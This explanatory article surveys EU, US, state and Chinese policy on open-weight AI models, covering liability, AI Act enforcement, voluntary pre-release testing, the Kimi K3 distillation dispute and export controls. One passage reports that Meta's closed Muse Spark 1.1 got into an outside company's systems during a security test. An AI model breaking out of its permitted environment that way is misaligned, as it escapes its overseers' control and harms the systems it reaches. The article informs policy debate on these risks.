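
The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A patient injured by a faulty AI medical assistant could therefore sue the company that fine-tuned and sold it, but probably not a hobbyist who shared an earlier version. Victims of fraud are in a worse position because they rarely know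 which model the fraudster used or who altered it.

### How far European enforcement has gone

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and it can order the developer to reduce risks or to withdraw or recall the model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

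The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, but the Commission has not published a full list, so it is unclear how many developers of open-weight models received a request. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, while campaigners were still urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removing models from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's capacity is limited, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

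A recall of open weights could reach hosting platforms and inference providers but not private copies, and two newer European rules have the same limit. AI systems must now mark the text, images and sound they produce so that software can recognise them, and systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. A ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The ban addresses the best-documented harm from open image models. Regulators can use it against an app or website, but image generators people have already downloaded will keep working.

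### A voluntary American review without open weights

American policy has treated published weights more leniently than closed ones. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for evidence of risk but not restrict them for now. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

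In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new system for testing AI models before release. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before launch. The White House showed companies the details on 4 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they were still secret.

People at the briefings told Axios that the system covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), sources told American media that the government might later review an open-weight model if its abilities jumped.

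The exemption is hard to defend in the case of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this is no reason to test it less. If anything, it is a reason to test it more, because Meta can repair or withdraw a hosted model but not weights that others have downloaded. Testers could measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would answer the usual objection to testing open-weight models, which is that anyone can strip the safeguards after a model passes.

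A voluntary system would also work poorly for Chinese models because it relies on the developer's cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) makes this point and adds that the exemption left the government's policy on those models unsettled.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's launch in July started a dispute about whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models. News outlets reported that the administration was reviving plans for a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign companies that had trained models on answers from American models, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and of gaining access to restricted chips, partly through computing centres in Thailand.

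Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, that open weights prevent a few companies from dominating AI, and that early restrictions would drive innovation abroad. They wanted the government to address unlawful copying with narrow rules and leave ordinary distillation alone.

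None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August. Many signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and others host them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter than the letter, telling Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used".

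Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's own statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

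- keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China;
- act against distillation on an industrial scale;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years. He acknowledges that his testing proposal would need China's cooperation to be effective.

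In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic's position would block much of what makes these models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft, and doubts that Moonshot had enough time to distil Fable 5. He also expects American restrictions to leave the rest of the world building on Chinese models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, which would slow its competitors. But this doesn't weaken Amodei's argument against a ban, because a ban would have protected Anthropic from competition.

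### What a ban or export control could reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both hosted models for all customers worldwide (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can switch off downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Khawam concludes that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

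Governments can act before a model is trained by restricting the chips its developer needs. Two bills in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, would tighten limits on chip exports and their enforcement. They could delay the next Chinese model but would not affect existing ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying more on the companies that provide access to models.

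After a model is released, governments can restrict its use mainly through the companies that host it or pass requests to it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the Commerce Department could use an existing power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese services. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the products of one Russian company, Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars. The article recommends publishing test results first, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

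MacCarthy favours banning any model that fails a safety test and thinks pressure on platforms and cloud companies would push banned models underground. That pressure would probably work better against the largest models than against small ones that people already have on their laptops. A ban could also make some users harder to identify, because customers of American inference providers might move to a foreign host or their own servers.

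### Congress, federal agencies and the states

The restrictions in force are narrower. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban on federal systems to all AI models from countries the United States classes as foreign adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). An agency can enforce such a rule by checking its own computers, but it could not check the public's.

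Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint investigation of three that did: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. DoorDash had also signed the open letter. The committees fear that Chinese models will become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. They note that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can rename them and build them into other products. One group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". If companies had to list the models in their products, regulators would learn about many business users, but criminals would be very unlikely to file a list.

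The committees also cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Whether a rule on hosting could have helped depends on where the model ran. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have closed the account.

State laws apply earlier, to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Huxiu notes that later training counts towards the total. By the rule of thumb above, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, probably far more than it had. The law may therefore not cover even the largest open-weight models. An Illinois act also mentions a model's development, according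 to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin at deployment.

### China promotes release and issues guidance

China's government encourages open-weight releases. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. They quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports that tie foreign users to Chinese technology. The committees are hostile to China, but the policy would help explain why so many Chinese developers publish their weights.

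China also has voluntary safety guidance for developers, open-source communities and others, in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026. Such guidance may affect what a developer tests or which models a Chinese platform agrees to host, but someone running a copy abroad deals with neither the developer nor the platform.

China could have a much larger effect by stopping releases. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the best open-weight model available elsewhere would be further behind the best closed models.

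### What it would take to identify downloaders

Requiring an export licence for weights that are not yet public comes closer to identifying users than any other measure under discussion. According to another article in Just Security, developers would have to verify the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. An email address would not be enough, because the developer would need to know each person's nationality. Anthropic could not determine nationality quickly even for customers with accounts.

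A developer in that position would probably keep the model closed or give it only to a short list of vetted organisations. If it did release the weights to anyone who passed an identity check, the government would know who received the first copies, but one of those recipients could pass the files on, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA models in 2023. The rule would not cover weights that are already public, and a developer in another country could ignore it.
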